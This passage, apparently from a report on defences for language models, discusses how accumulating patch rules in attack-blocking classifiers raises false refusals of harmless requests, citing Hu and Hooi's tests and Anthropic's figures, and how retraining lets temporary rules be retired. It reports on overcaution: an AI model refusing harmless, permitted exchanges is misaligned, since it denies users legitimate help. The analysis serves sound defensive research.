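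Repairs can also make a defence more annoying to use. If each new rule flags another 0.01% of harmless exchanges, 30 rules will flag 0.3%, six times the rate Anthropic reported for its whole production system. False refusals rose in Hu and Hooi's tests, which suggests that this is a real problem for defences that keep adding rules. Their system has no explicit way to remove rules that are no longer useful.

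Retraining can partly avoid this problem. Peng and colleagues set their updated guard's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged, and Anthropic's August retraining of its biology classifier sharply reduced the number of requests it diverted. Once a retrained classifier reliably catches an attack, the developer can switch off the temporary rule written for that attack, rerun the old attacks, and delete the rule if no additional ones get through.
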